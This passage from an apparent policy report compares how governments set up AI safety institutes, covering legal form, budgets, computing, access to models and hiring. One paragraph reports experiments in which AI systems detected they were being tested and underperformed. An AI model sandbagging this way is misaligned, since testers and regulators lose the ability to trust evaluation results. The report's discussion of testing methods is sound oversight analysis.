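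A later prime minister can change such an institute just as quickly. In July 2026 Andy Burnham broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announces the move in part of one sentence. The government website now lists the AI Security Institute under the Cabinet Office, although the institute's own site still named the old department at the end of November. Ministers had earlier explained the institute's security role to Parliament in a written statement, which needs no vote, in February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

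Australian ministers used the same form. They placed their institute under the industry department, so it follows that department's ordinary hiring and procurement rules. They had no obvious bill to put it in, because the government had dropped its plans for a dedicated AI act, according to Information Age. The department's duty to answer freedom of information requests also covers the institute, and outsiders obtained the plan for setting it up this way.

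### An order to an existing agency

President Biden directed the founding of the US institute, according to NIST, but his executive order only assigned its first tasks. The institute was legally part of NIST, an agency Congress had created long before, so it did not have to close when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The drawback is that the president and the commerce secretary can rename or redirect the institute without asking Congress. As part of a federal agency, it must also follow federal hiring and procurement rules. Its records are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets. A separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without authority.

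### Designating an existing centre

Singapore's method was the fastest because it required almost no changes. According to NTU Singapore, IMDA, the government board, made the Digital Trust Centre the country's institute. The centre already had researchers, premises and a grant that ran from October 2022. IMDA and the National Research Foundation funded the grant under a national research plan, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*.

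IMDA could probably withdraw the title as easily as it gave it, and the centre would continue as a research centre. The two funders could also let the grant lapse, which would leave the institute with its title but nobody to do the testing. The centre's researchers presumably follow the university's rules on pay and purchasing, while IMDA's officials follow government board rules. A developer that wants to protect its secrets therefore has to deal with two organisations.

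### A state-owned company

Malaysia replaced its temporary National AI Office with a public company, AI Malaysia Berhad. AI Malaysia's stated reasons for the change are the company's broader mandate, "greater operational agility" and ability to attract specialists. "Agility" probably refers to setting its own salaries and buying equipment under its own procedures, as companies usually can, but AI Malaysia's public explanation doesn't cover the company's pay or procurement rules.

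Registering a company takes little time. Most of the 23 months in the table went on running the temporary office and drafting the national action plan. A company's owner can also wind it up or change its purpose without an act of Parliament, so when the government calls AI Malaysia "permanent", it is stating an intention.

The company form also carries less authority than ministers implied. Before the launch, the digital minister said a permanent form would let the office oversee and coordinate AI affairs, according to Bernama. Company law does not give a company power over ministries, so that authority has to come from the Cabinet.

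Malaysia's safety institute is part of a company, AI Malaysia, and is not incorporated separately. AI Malaysia also has to carry out the national plan for spreading AI. The institute's testers therefore work for an organisation that succeeds when people adopt AI, and a damaging test result could be awkward for the colleagues carrying out that plan.

### A body named in legislation

Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act covers the country's AI safety institute, according to the official article list from KLRI (2026), the Korean legislation institute. A member of the National Assembly introduced the first bill in July 2020, and the Assembly merged 19 bills and passed the result on 26 December 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) planned a one-year grace period before the act took effect, and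 it came into force on 22 January 2026.

The act gave a legal basis to an institute that had opened a month before the vote. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) nonetheless describes the act as establishing the institute. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, officials had visited Britain, the United States and Japan, worked out a plan with advisory and preparatory committees, and given the institute divisions for policy, evaluation and technology.

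That basis is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't oblige the science minister to act. The minister may establish, designate or operate the institute, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains, but one who lost interest might stop using the article. The law left the details of how the government designates and runs the institute to a decree, on which the ministry consulted in November and December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation* (2025).

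The act also gave the institute few powers. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that the minister holds the power to investigate companies. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) argues that the legislature should amend Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate AI systems after their release.

Spain went further and created a separate agency, AESIA, to supervise AI. AESIA can inspect companies and punish them, so it is a regulator and not a safety institute under the 2024 definition. Its founding documents are still the clearest example of what creating a body by law involves:

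- **December 2021:** a budget law authorised the government to promote a law creating the agency.
- **December 2022:** a law on start-ups provided for the agency's creation.
- **August 2023:** the cabinet approved the agency's statute, its internal constitution, by decree.
- **December 2023:** the government announced the members of the governing council, as ESMARTCITY (2023) reported.
- **June 2024:** the official gazette published the appointment of the director, Ignacio Belda Reig (BOE (2024)).

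The last step came almost two and a half years after the first, even though the cabinet had used an urgent procedure for the decree.

BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023) gives AESIA its own legal personality, property and management. Like other public bodies, the agency must follow the laws on public contracts, budgets and transparency. It must also send its accounts to the national auditors and an annual report to parliament. Its staff have a duty of professional secrecy.

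AESIA is not fully independent of ministers. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI chairs it, and the ministry had to pay its costs until it had its own budget. The cabinet wrote the statute by decree and could presumably rewrite much of it the same way. But a minister who wanted to change the agency would have to follow a formal procedure, even to move its headquarters out of A Coruña.

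### Who answers for the British institute

The Frontier AI Taskforce set out its lines of accountability in its first progress report, and they carried over to the institute for as long as it remained in the science department. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, was the accounting officer and so answered personally to Parliament for how the department spent its money. Science ministers answered to Parliament for the taskforce's work. The taskforce's spending went into the department's annual accounts and was subject to the same Treasury controls as the department's other spending. The chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.

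Hogarth therefore had a lot of influence but little formal authority. If he had wanted an expensive computing contract that the permanent secretary considered poor value, he could have gone straight to the prime minister. But under the general rules of British government, the permanent secretary could still have refused to approve the contract without a written instruction from a minister, who would then have had to defend the purchase to Parliament.

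Reporting to both Sunak and Donelan could also have caused trouble if they had disagreed about what the taskforce was for. There is little sign that they did in 2023, when both were promoting the Bletchley summit.

The move to the Cabinet Office has brought the institute closer to the prime minister, and its accounting officer is presumably now the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary. In September 2026 Jade Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 one, sits beside the prime minister's own staff and drives the government's AI strategy. Two months later the institute's directors wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security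 Institute*, 2026).

The government promised to look for a chief executive to run the institute, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. Three years later, the people running it are still called directors. The title is a common civil service rank and reflects the institute's legal form.

Changing the host also takes money and time. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, says such reorganisations could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, citing new computer systems, the alignment of civil servants' salaries and lost productivity. That figure is for whole departments, and the institute's share would be small. Dunlop's worry about coordination is more relevant. The AI minister was supported by one department and now has responsibilities in two, neither of which hosts the government's main digital team.

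### What "start-up inside government" can mean

Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government", but the same report stated that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Taken literally, the two descriptions conflict, because the taskforce, unlike a start-up, could not offer its staff shares, choose suppliers as it liked or spend money without Treasury oversight.

Two of the rules particularly affect AI researchers. Every appointment had to comply with the department's conflict-of-interest policy, and many of the best candidates work for AI companies or own shares in them. People who left came under the government's business appointment rules, which can delay or restrict a former official's next job. A researcher who hoped to return to a developer after two years had to consider that risk.

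Hogarth could copy the way start-ups work. He had a small team, published early and brought in partners for skills the team lacked. The taskforce also had help that most new government units don't get. Sunak released Ollie Ilott, a senior official in his private office, to run the civil service side, and data scientists at Downing Street worked with the taskforce on computing infrastructure.

The prime minister's interest therefore probably did more than the institute's legal form to speed up the British founding. Australia chose the same form and was much slower, even allowing for the head start that the taskforce gave Britain. A government that copies the British structure without the same support from its leader should expect a pace closer to Australia's.

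### The work Britain left out of the institute

The taskforce had a wider mission than the institute that replaced it. Two of its jobs stayed with the department's policy teams: finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

After the split, the institute and the other work both stayed in the department, under the same ministers and permanent secretary. The government had divided the work between teams, which separates it less than dividing it between organisations would.

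The split was probably still worthwhile. If the testers had also had to find uses for AI in hospitals, they would have had a reason to hope that the tests went well. The split also meant that Hogarth's researchers did not have to work on public-service projects. The drawback was that people choosing AI tools for the government no longer worked in the same unit as people who knew the models' weaknesses. The UK government planned to address this by having the institute pass information to other teams, including the department's Central AI Risk Function.

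Burnham's 2026 reorganisation moved public-sector adoption to the Cabinet Office along with the institute, so the two still share a host. Industrial policy is now more scattered. For example, according to Raconteur, the Cabinet Office and the new business department jointly govern the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in domestic companies.

### Whether to wait for a law

The best argument for starting without legislation is that it saves time. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024. If it had waited for the country's act to take effect, it would have opened 14 months later, in January 2026. That delay is longer than the gap the British institute has measured between closed models and the open-weight models that match them, so an ability that only a few companies' models had when a bill passed could be free to download before the institute tested anything.

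Ministers can also correct a mistake more easily if it is not in a statute. The Australian government briefly promised its institute a compliance role. If it had put that promise into an act, officials would have had to ask Parliament to amend the act or build the institute around a job they no longer wanted it to do. Officials also learn from early testing what powers they lack, and that should lead to a better law later.

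Legislating first has advantages that an announcement lacks. Parliament can give an institute the right to demand access to a model, protect it from a minister who dislikes its findings and make it a crime to leak a developer's secrets. The government also has to settle in public, during the debate, what the institute is for. Supporters of bills to put the British and American institutes into law make some of these points.

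How much a founding act helps an institute depends on what the act contains. A government could take four years to pass a law and end up with an institute no better able to examine a model than Britain's was after a week. South Korea's statute provides for its institute but doesn't give it the minister's investigative powers. Spain's agency has strong powers, but it took years to set up and became a different kind of body.

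For most governments, it therefore makes sense to open the institute by ministerial decision and legislate once it has some experience. South Korea did roughly this, though its act came too soon after the opening to draw much on the institute's work. The risk is that ministers never get round to legislating. Britain has run its institute for three years without an act.

### A developer's confidential data

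The choice of legal act and host has practical consequences when an institute asks a developer for an unreleased model and an explanation of its safeguards. Both would be valuable to competitors and to anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Before handing them over, the developer will want to know who can see them, what happens to a person who leaks them and whether the government can use them against the company.

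An institute without its own law can still protect confidential information reasonably well from outsiders. British officials can sign a confidentiality agreement, and freedom of information law has exemptions for confidential and commercially sensitive material. Australian officials blacked out large parts of the plan they released. But officials may have to defend an exemption each time someone asks for a document, whereas a statute can forbid disclosure altogether.

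The host matters more for leaks by insiders, because civil servants can face prosecution for some disclosures, while researchers at a university or a company may be bound only by their contracts. Legislation can close this gap. South Korea's act, for example, treats certain people as public officials when the criminal law is applied. If this covers the institute's researchers, they could face criminal penalties, which an employment contract cannot impose.

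An institute without enforcement powers has an advantage in getting developers to disclose weaknesses. AESIA's staff must keep what they learn confidential, but the agency can also fine companies, so a developer might hesitate to volunteer a weakness. The British institute can't fine anyone, though it too would have to decide in advance whether to pass findings to regulators.

If a developer refuses to cooperate, only legislation helps, and even that has limits. In the autumn 2026 dispute over British access to American models, a British act could have put pressure on the companies but would not have bound the White House.

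A change of host raises a further problem, because the new department has to keep the old one's promises. When Burnham moved the British institute, its confidential files presumably went with it to a department that leads on AI adoption across the civil service and may therefore buy from the developers whose models the institute tests. A short act could restrict test data to the institute's staff whichever department hosts them, punish leaks and prevent other officials from using the data in purchasing or enforcement. The act would not need to create the institute, so ministers could open it first and protect the early tests by contract while Parliament considered the bill.

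## Money, computing power and access to models

What a safety institute can test depends on its budget, the computing power it can use and what developers agree to share, because few institutes have a legal right to examine a model.

### Budgets by year

Governments tend to announce an institute's budget as a single total, but the number of years it covers varies. Australia's A$29.9 million covers four years, an average of about A$7.5 million a year, which is less than the US institute's $10 million for one year.

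The table shows the resources of five institutes for one year, around 2026. The conversions use round exchange rates of US$1.35 to the pound, US$0.73 to the Canadian dollar and US$0.70 to the Australian dollar. They ignore inflation and the fact that financial years start on different dates.

| Institute | Announced total | Period | One year | Calculation | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £240 million | Several years, from the 2025 spending review | £66 million | 66 × 1.35 | 89 million |
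| US | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million | | 10 million |
| Singapore | S$50 million (whole research centre) | From October 2022 | A$11 million | 11 × 0.70 | 7.7 million |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Four years from 2025–26 | A$10.5 million in 2026–27 | 10.5 × 0.70 | 7.4 million |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years from 2024–25 | C$10 million on average | 10 × 0.73 | 7.3 million |

The British institute has about nine times as much as the American one, and the other three are not far behind the Americans.

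Both British figures come from an opinion column in Mint. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last just over three and a half years. Two Australian comparisons are roughly consistent with the column. Weatherall converts the 2025 allocation to about A$460 million, and Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* puts the annual budget at A$120 million, or about £62 million at the same exchange rate.

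The British government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023. In the founding paper, it promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed that much. The paper did not state the yearly amount, which made the promise easy to misread. In February 2024 Rumman Chowdhury, who had joined the British team the previous autumn, told VentureBeat that Britain had $100 million, "to the tune of $10 million a year", apparently spreading the initial sum over a decade.

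In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million but similarly did not say over what period, although it specified three years for a smaller grant to the AI Economics Institute. The new money would raise the institute's annual budget to about £106 million if spread over three years, or almost triple the current budget if spent in one.

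The American institute received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would double that, and its sponsor thinks the institute needs about $100 million. The first $10 million came late. Fiscal 2024 began in October 2023, but senators were still requesting the money in January, and Chowdhury called the institute an "unfunded mandate" in her February interview. In April 2023 Anthropic, an AI developer, had called for $15 million in public money for NIST's work on measuring AI and setting standards, which is more than the institute received in any of its first three fiscal years.

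Canada's five years of funding start in 2024–25, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024*. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes the C$50 million as an initial budget. Only part of it can pay for government testing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) explains that researchers propose the projects run through CIFAR, and the government chooses only those that go to the National Research Council.

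The Australian budget has the clearest yearly breakdown. The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* lists A$3.6 million for 2025–26, then A$10.5 million, A$7.8 million and A$8.0 million for the next three years. These add up to A$29.9 million, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the total as A$29.8 million, presumably because of rounding. The department also lists A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30 onwards, so the institute's funding will continue after the first four years. The institute probably cannot expect much extra help from the department, because in the same budget statement the government took A$152.4 million from the department over four years under the heading "reprioritisation", about five times what it gave the institute.

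Weatherall's figure of A$11 million a year for Singapore is about a fifth of the S$50 million grant to the research centre, so she may have averaged the grant over five years. The amount for AI safety alone is probably lower.

Yearly figures change some of the comparisons that politicians make. At a Senate hearing a few weeks after the Australian institute's head was appointed, the independent senator David Pocock asked why it had so much less money than its British and Canadian counterparts. The gap with Britain is large on any measure. In 2026–27 the Australian institute has about as much as the Canadian one has in an average year, but the gap with Canada opens again afterwards. Ayres, the industry minister, replied that the institute would get stronger over time. He also said that the government had placed it inside a department, as Britain and Canada had, though that has little to do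 with money.

Budgets are also an imperfect guide to how much testing an institute can do. The British institute gives some of its money to outside researchers. The American one borrows evaluators from other agencies, which presumably pay their salaries. By May 2026 the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Even if it had spent its whole budget of about $26 million since October 2023 on them, they would have cost it less than $650,000 each on average.

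Testing models costs far less than building them. Weatherall notes that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. The five institutes' combined yearly budgets would cover less than two and a half days of that spending.

### What specialists thought Australia needed

In late 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors polled 139 experts in AI safety and policy about the planned Australian institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that more than half would not take a job there if its budget were below A$10 million a year. According to Failure First, a website on AI safety testing, 77% recommended at least A$25 million a year and over half suggested more than A$50 million.

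The institute is badly underfunded, judging by these answers. Its budget exceeds A$10 million in only one of the four years, and A$25 million is more than three times its yearly average. Even A$50 million (about US$35 million) would be well under half of the British budget.

The respondents know more than most people about what testing involves, but many could gain from a larger institute as employees, partners or grant recipients. The survey itself asked what would attract them to a job there. On its fundraising page, Good Ancestors describes itself as an advocacy organisation that devotes about 80% of its effort to AI safety, and says the British institute funded some of its research. Such a group would probably have recommended a large budget whatever the institute's plans were.

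The A$10 million answer is the weaker of the two, because people don't always act on conditions they set in a survey. Ninety per cent also said that an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker. Yet the government has found a head and some technical specialists for an institute that follows ordinary civil service hiring rules, though this doesn't show how many good candidates stayed away.

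The A$25 million answer is easier to understand given the remit respondents wanted. About 58% wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as privacy and bias, 31% wanted only catastrophic risks and 11% only the broader harms. Covering both costs more, so a government with A$7.5 million a year could reasonably accept the experts' view of costs and choose a narrower remit. A list of planned tests with a price for each would be a better basis for the budget than a survey.

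### Computing power

Some tests need very little of the institute's own computing power. When staff test a closed model, they usually send it questions over the internet, and the model runs on machines that the developer owns or rents. The institute's computers only have to send the questions and score the answers.

Staff need far more computing power to run a large open-weight model themselves, or to retrain one to test whether its safeguards survive. "White-box" testing, in which researchers examine what happens inside a model as it runs, also requires a machine that can hold the whole model.

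The UK government gave its institute priority use of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded computers for AI researchers, so the institute didn't have to buy a supercomputer out of its own budget. The resource includes Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that the taskforce was still waiting for in October 2023. Priority is useful because a test before a model's release has a deadline, whereas a university project can usually wait. Academics wait longer as a result. The government did not specify in the founding paper how many hours the institute would get, so the size of this subsidy is unclear.

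Only a country that already has such machines can copy the arrangement. Failure First expects that, for the foreseeable future, the Australian institute will need the developers' infrastructure to run its own white-box tests on the largest models. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a parliamentary inquiry proposed spending A$200 million a year for ten years on high-performance computing for research. That is 19 times the institute's budget in its best-funded year, so the institute could not pay for computing on that scale itself.

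In November 2026 the inquiry committee recommended that the government consider requiring large AI infrastructure projects to reserve some of their computing power for uses in the national interest. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Academy welcomed the idea but complained that the committee had not explained how to pay for public computing. The Academy proposed a levy of 2.5% on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators. If the government takes up either idea, the institute should ask for a guaranteed share of the computing power before officials settle the rules, because universities will want it too.

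Other institutes seem to have published less about their computers. Singapore's testers work at a university and some Canadian projects go to the National Research Council's laboratories, so both can presumably use their hosts' equipment. The American institute's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. That requires secure computers, which the defence and energy departments are more likely to have than NIST.

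Using closed models also costs money, which developers sometimes offer to cover. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the safety institute, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is up to twice the government's £100 million contribution, although the credits cost the companies less than their face value. The credits will let the lab do much more work, but they will make it harder to switch to other developers' models, which the lab would have to pay for.

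### From pledges to written agreements

In June 2023, three developers promised the British taskforce priority access to their models, but that promise did not pass automatically to the institute. In the institute's founding paper that November, the UK government wrote only that it would "seek" the same access for it.

The testing agreement at Bletchley covered nine companies and was meant to include unreleased models. But it too was voluntary, and companies were reportedly slow to honour it.

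The American institute chose to sign agreements with individual developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research, and NIST expects them to improve the government's understanding of international competition in AI.

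A written agreement is better than a pledge because staff on both sides can still check the terms after the people who negotiated them have left. But it does not make access permanent. The government initiated the renegotiation, and a developer could presumably ask for new terms too.

Australia's AI Safety Institute has looser arrangements with frontier developers, based on memorandums of understanding, which usually create no legal duties. It also contributes to the international network's joint tests, which give a small institute experience with methods it could not develop alone.

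Canada secured its institute's budget before deciding how much access to models it wanted. The Logic reported at the launch that the institute's mandate included testing models, but that officials were still working out which risks to check for and whether to test systems before release. Whether to test before release affects the access an institute needs, because one that tests only released models can start with the access any customer has.

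### What testers can and cannot see

According to NIST, developers frequently give the American institute versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, a tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have answered correctly. Testers can find that out from a version without safeguards, then use the ordinary version to measure how hard it is to get the same information past the safeguards.

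An institute with access only to the public version of a model must bypass its safeguards before testing what they block. If the model then gives a poor answer, staff cannot be sure whether it lacks the knowledge or their method of bypassing the safeguards was weak.

NIST's announcement mentions neither model weights nor training data. Without the weights, testers have to judge a model by its answers and actions, which can be misleading. Weatherall points to experiments in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and underperformed. White-box methods might help reveal this but are still imperfect. Without the training data, testers can't easily check whether a model has already seen their questions.

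Testers also depend on the developer for basic facts about the test. A developer may keep changing a model until its release, so findings about the version tested in March may not hold for the one released in April. EU officials can legally demand weights and source code, but the American and British institutes have to negotiate any access.

### Whether a larger budget buys better access

In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations in April 2026, the Australian MP Kate Chaney argued that the British institute gets early access to new models because it has 16 times the funding of the Australian one. The British institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos, she wrote, while Australia had not. She added that developers she had spoken to respected the British institute.

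Money probably helps an institute get access to models, because it pays for a team whose findings are useful to the developer. But the American institute has agreements with five leading developers and a budget only slightly larger than Australia's in 2026–27. Its advantage is that the companies are American and answer to the same government. Britain also won its first promises of access when its taskforce had hardly any researchers, although it did have £100 million.

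The events of 2026 are further evidence against Chaney's explanation. In June the US government briefly restricted the most advanced models to US nationals, and Australian researchers and companies lost access, according to the Academy of Science. A larger Australian institute would not have prevented that. In the autumn the British institute, which has the largest budget of the five, had to wait while ministers negotiated with Washington.

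A small institute can be more useful by offering something developers lack. One respondent to the Good Ancestors survey suggested that Australia use its expertise in agricultural pathogens and quarantine to evaluate the biological risks of AI. This would cost less than running all the tests the British institute runs, and it would give developers a reason to share models with Australia as well as Britain.

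### Dependence on developers' goodwill

Critics object that an institute cannot judge companies impartially if it needs their permission to work. A developer that dislikes a finding can delay or refuse access to its next model without breaking any law. Staff know this, so even without a threat they may soften a report, leave out a company's name or decide that a result is too uncertain to publish. Araujo and colleagues reported a version of this concern in 2024.

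Institutes have ties to the industry beyond access to models. The UK government planned to take staff on secondment from developers. The American institute is meant to be industry's main contact in government, a role in which good relations count as success. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House science committee wrote to NIST with concerns about a planned research partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank that VentureBeat describes as tied to the AI industry and technology billionaires. They complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process for research grants connected to the institute.

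Defenders reply that if an institute refused to deal with developers on voluntary terms, the companies would release the same models and the government would know less about them. Developers also have reasons to cooperate: they learn about flaws before customers or attackers find them, and government testers know things about weapons and hacking that a company cannot easily learn elsewhere. NIST says the agreements lead to voluntary improvements in products, which would be impossible if the institute reported only good news.

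An institute needs developers' voluntary cooperation only to test models before release or without safeguards. It can download open-weight models without asking anyone, and it can buy access to released models, the kind that the British institute tested in April 2024. A government can also legislate for access if the developer is in its jurisdiction. But tests before release and without safeguards are among the most valuable, so a new institute should accept the voluntary access it can get.

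It is hard to tell how much harm institutes' dependence on developers does, because the evidence would be in the institutes' unpublished reports. NIST gives the number of American evaluations but not how many led a developer to change a model or delay a release. Critics can therefore treat the missing information as a sign of leniency, while defenders can attribute it to confidentiality.

An institute can reduce the risk by paying for its own use of models, so that a company cannot punish it by withdrawing credits. If it has computers that can run large open-weight models, it can keep testing those during a dispute with a developer. Agreements with several developers also make the loss of one less damaging.

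An institute has the best chance of getting good terms in an access agreement before its tests produce a result the developer dislikes. The agreement should let the developer correct factual errors and remove trade secrets or dangerous details, but the institute should write the conclusions and decide when to publish them.

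## How institutes recruit leaders and technical staff

A new institute needs a head whom both ministers and AI developers take seriously, and researchers who know how to test a frontier model. Few such researchers work for governments, and many work for the companies whose models the institute will test. Those companies pay far more than a civil service can. Former company staff may also own shares in their old employer or feel loyal to it, and the British and American governments have dealt with this very differently.

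### Choosing a head

Britain split the job of leading its institute between a chair and a director. Ian Hogarth, the chair, had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written a yearly report on the state of AI since 2018, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He knew many of the people he wanted to recruit, but he had invested in some of their companies and had spent his career in business. Ollie Ilott, the director, was a civil servant who had run the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office. Before that he had worked on Brexit and on strategy for the government's COVID taskforce, according to his official biography at the science department (DSIT), *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

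Hogarth could persuade researchers to leave well-paid jobs, and Ilott knew how to get them contracts, desks and budgets. Neither was a working AI researcher, so they still needed research directors to decide what to test. They also had to get along, because Hogarth, as chair, had direct access to the prime minister and could easily have overruled Ilott, the director.

Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, was a lawyer who came from the White House. Her background suited the job, which was largely negotiation, and the institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI less than seven months after she was appointed. She relied on others for technical judgement, especially Elham Tabassi of NIST and Paul Christiano. The U.S. Department of Commerce also gave her a chief of staff, Mara Quintero Campbell, who had managed internal operations for 300 people at another of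 its agencies. Of the seven leaders, four came directly from government, two from universities and one, Christiano, from a non-profit.

Kate Conroy, the head of the Australian institute, has a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University and a first degree that included the philosophy and psychology of statistics, according to *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, a speaker biography from the Australian think tank ASPI. Her practical experience is in setting rules for the use of AI. She helped write a framework for governments that became Australia's national standard in 2024, and she worked on the air force's first AI system to run live inside an aircraft, Australia's ABC News reported. She kept her air force role after joining the institute, much as Japan's Akiko Murakami kept her insurance posts.

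Conroy's career has given her a good understanding of how public servants and soldiers use AI, which is useful for an institute that has to advise regulators, but it includes little work on frontier models. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources had advertised for someone with "deep familiarity" with frontier AI and safety research, though it accepted degrees in subjects including mathematics, law and public policy. It advertised separately for a head of research and testing, and that appointment matters more than it would if the institute's head had tested models herself.

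The British institute has since had two more directors, both with government backgrounds. Adam Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the intelligence agency. His successor, Henry de Zoete, was a government adviser who had helped set up the institute and had founded a start-up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete therefore has some of both Hogarth's and Ilott's experience, which may make him less dependent on the chair.

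### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had a conflict of interest when he was appointed because he owned shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, whose business fell directly within the taskforce's scope.

He and the science department's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, agreed on a set of rules, which DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out:

- He would hold no investments directly related to the taskforce's work. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company outside the taskforce's scope.
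- He would take no part in purchasing decisions that involved companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He would not pass on non-public information from his government role.

The agreement also fixed the sale price of his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair. Without this rule, he could have profited from any rise in their value before he sold them, for example if the taskforce had praised a company's safeguards or the Bletchley summit had drawn investors to the industry.

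The rule was costly for Hogarth. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about US$4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth US$900 billion. An early investor's gain would have been smaller than this 225-fold increase because the company has issued new shares since. Hogarth told the newspaper that the choice was "expensive" but right.

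The arrangement had two weaknesses. First, the government initially kept its terms secret. Munby (2023) told a House of Lords committee in October that she had examined Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings in detail, but she refused to publish the agreement because it was commercially sensitive. Second, she wrote that measures were still being put in place, four months after he had started. Confidentiality may have helped him complete the sales, but Parliament had to take the arrangement on trust around the time of the summit.

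Hogarth remained a partner at Plural. He agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies within the institute's scope, but an investor who knows what unreleased models can do might quietly use that knowledge when judging other companies. Only a full-time chair with no other business would avoid this problem, and Britain might not have found one with Hogarth's contacts.

### The removal of Collin Burns

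The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the US institute. He started on Monday, 20 April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic, according to anonymous sources cited by the Washington Post. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarised the Post's story. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, wrote that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked at Anthropic.

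The Commerce Department gave no such reason. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. She also reported that Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the national security supply chain.

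Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had spent most of his career in government research. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, he had led the Energy Department's Office of Science, held several posts at the Office of Naval Research, and worked for three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Fall had no obvious ties to a frontier developer, but he resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department had announced him in April simply as the next director.

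Hogarth had a financial interest in Anthropic that he could sell, whereas the accounts of Burns's removal concern his past employment there, which he could not change. The accounts suggest that the White House objected to Anthropic in particular rather than to people from industry in general, because none of them mentions his time at OpenAI as a problem. Anthropic and the administration were in open dispute at the time.

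### Should experience at a leading company disqualify a candidate?

The case for disqualifying recent employees of AI developers is strongest for the head of an institute. A director negotiates with developers and decides what to publish about their models, and one who recently worked for a developer may still have friends there or hope to return. Rival developers might also hesitate to give an unreleased model to a competitor's former employee. A researcher with a conflict can hand the test to a colleague, but a director who stepped back from every decision about Anthropic, for example, would give up a large part of the job, since only a handful of companies build frontier models.

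However, few people have learned to test frontier models outside the companies that build them. A ban on hiring from those companies would have kept the British institute from hiring Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who led research teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would also have kept the American institute from hiring Christiano. People who leave a developer for a government salary may also be more critical of the industry than outsiders expect. Irving wrote that safety work at a company also speeds up AI progress, and that he had been uneasy living day to day with the arguments for accepting this trade-off.

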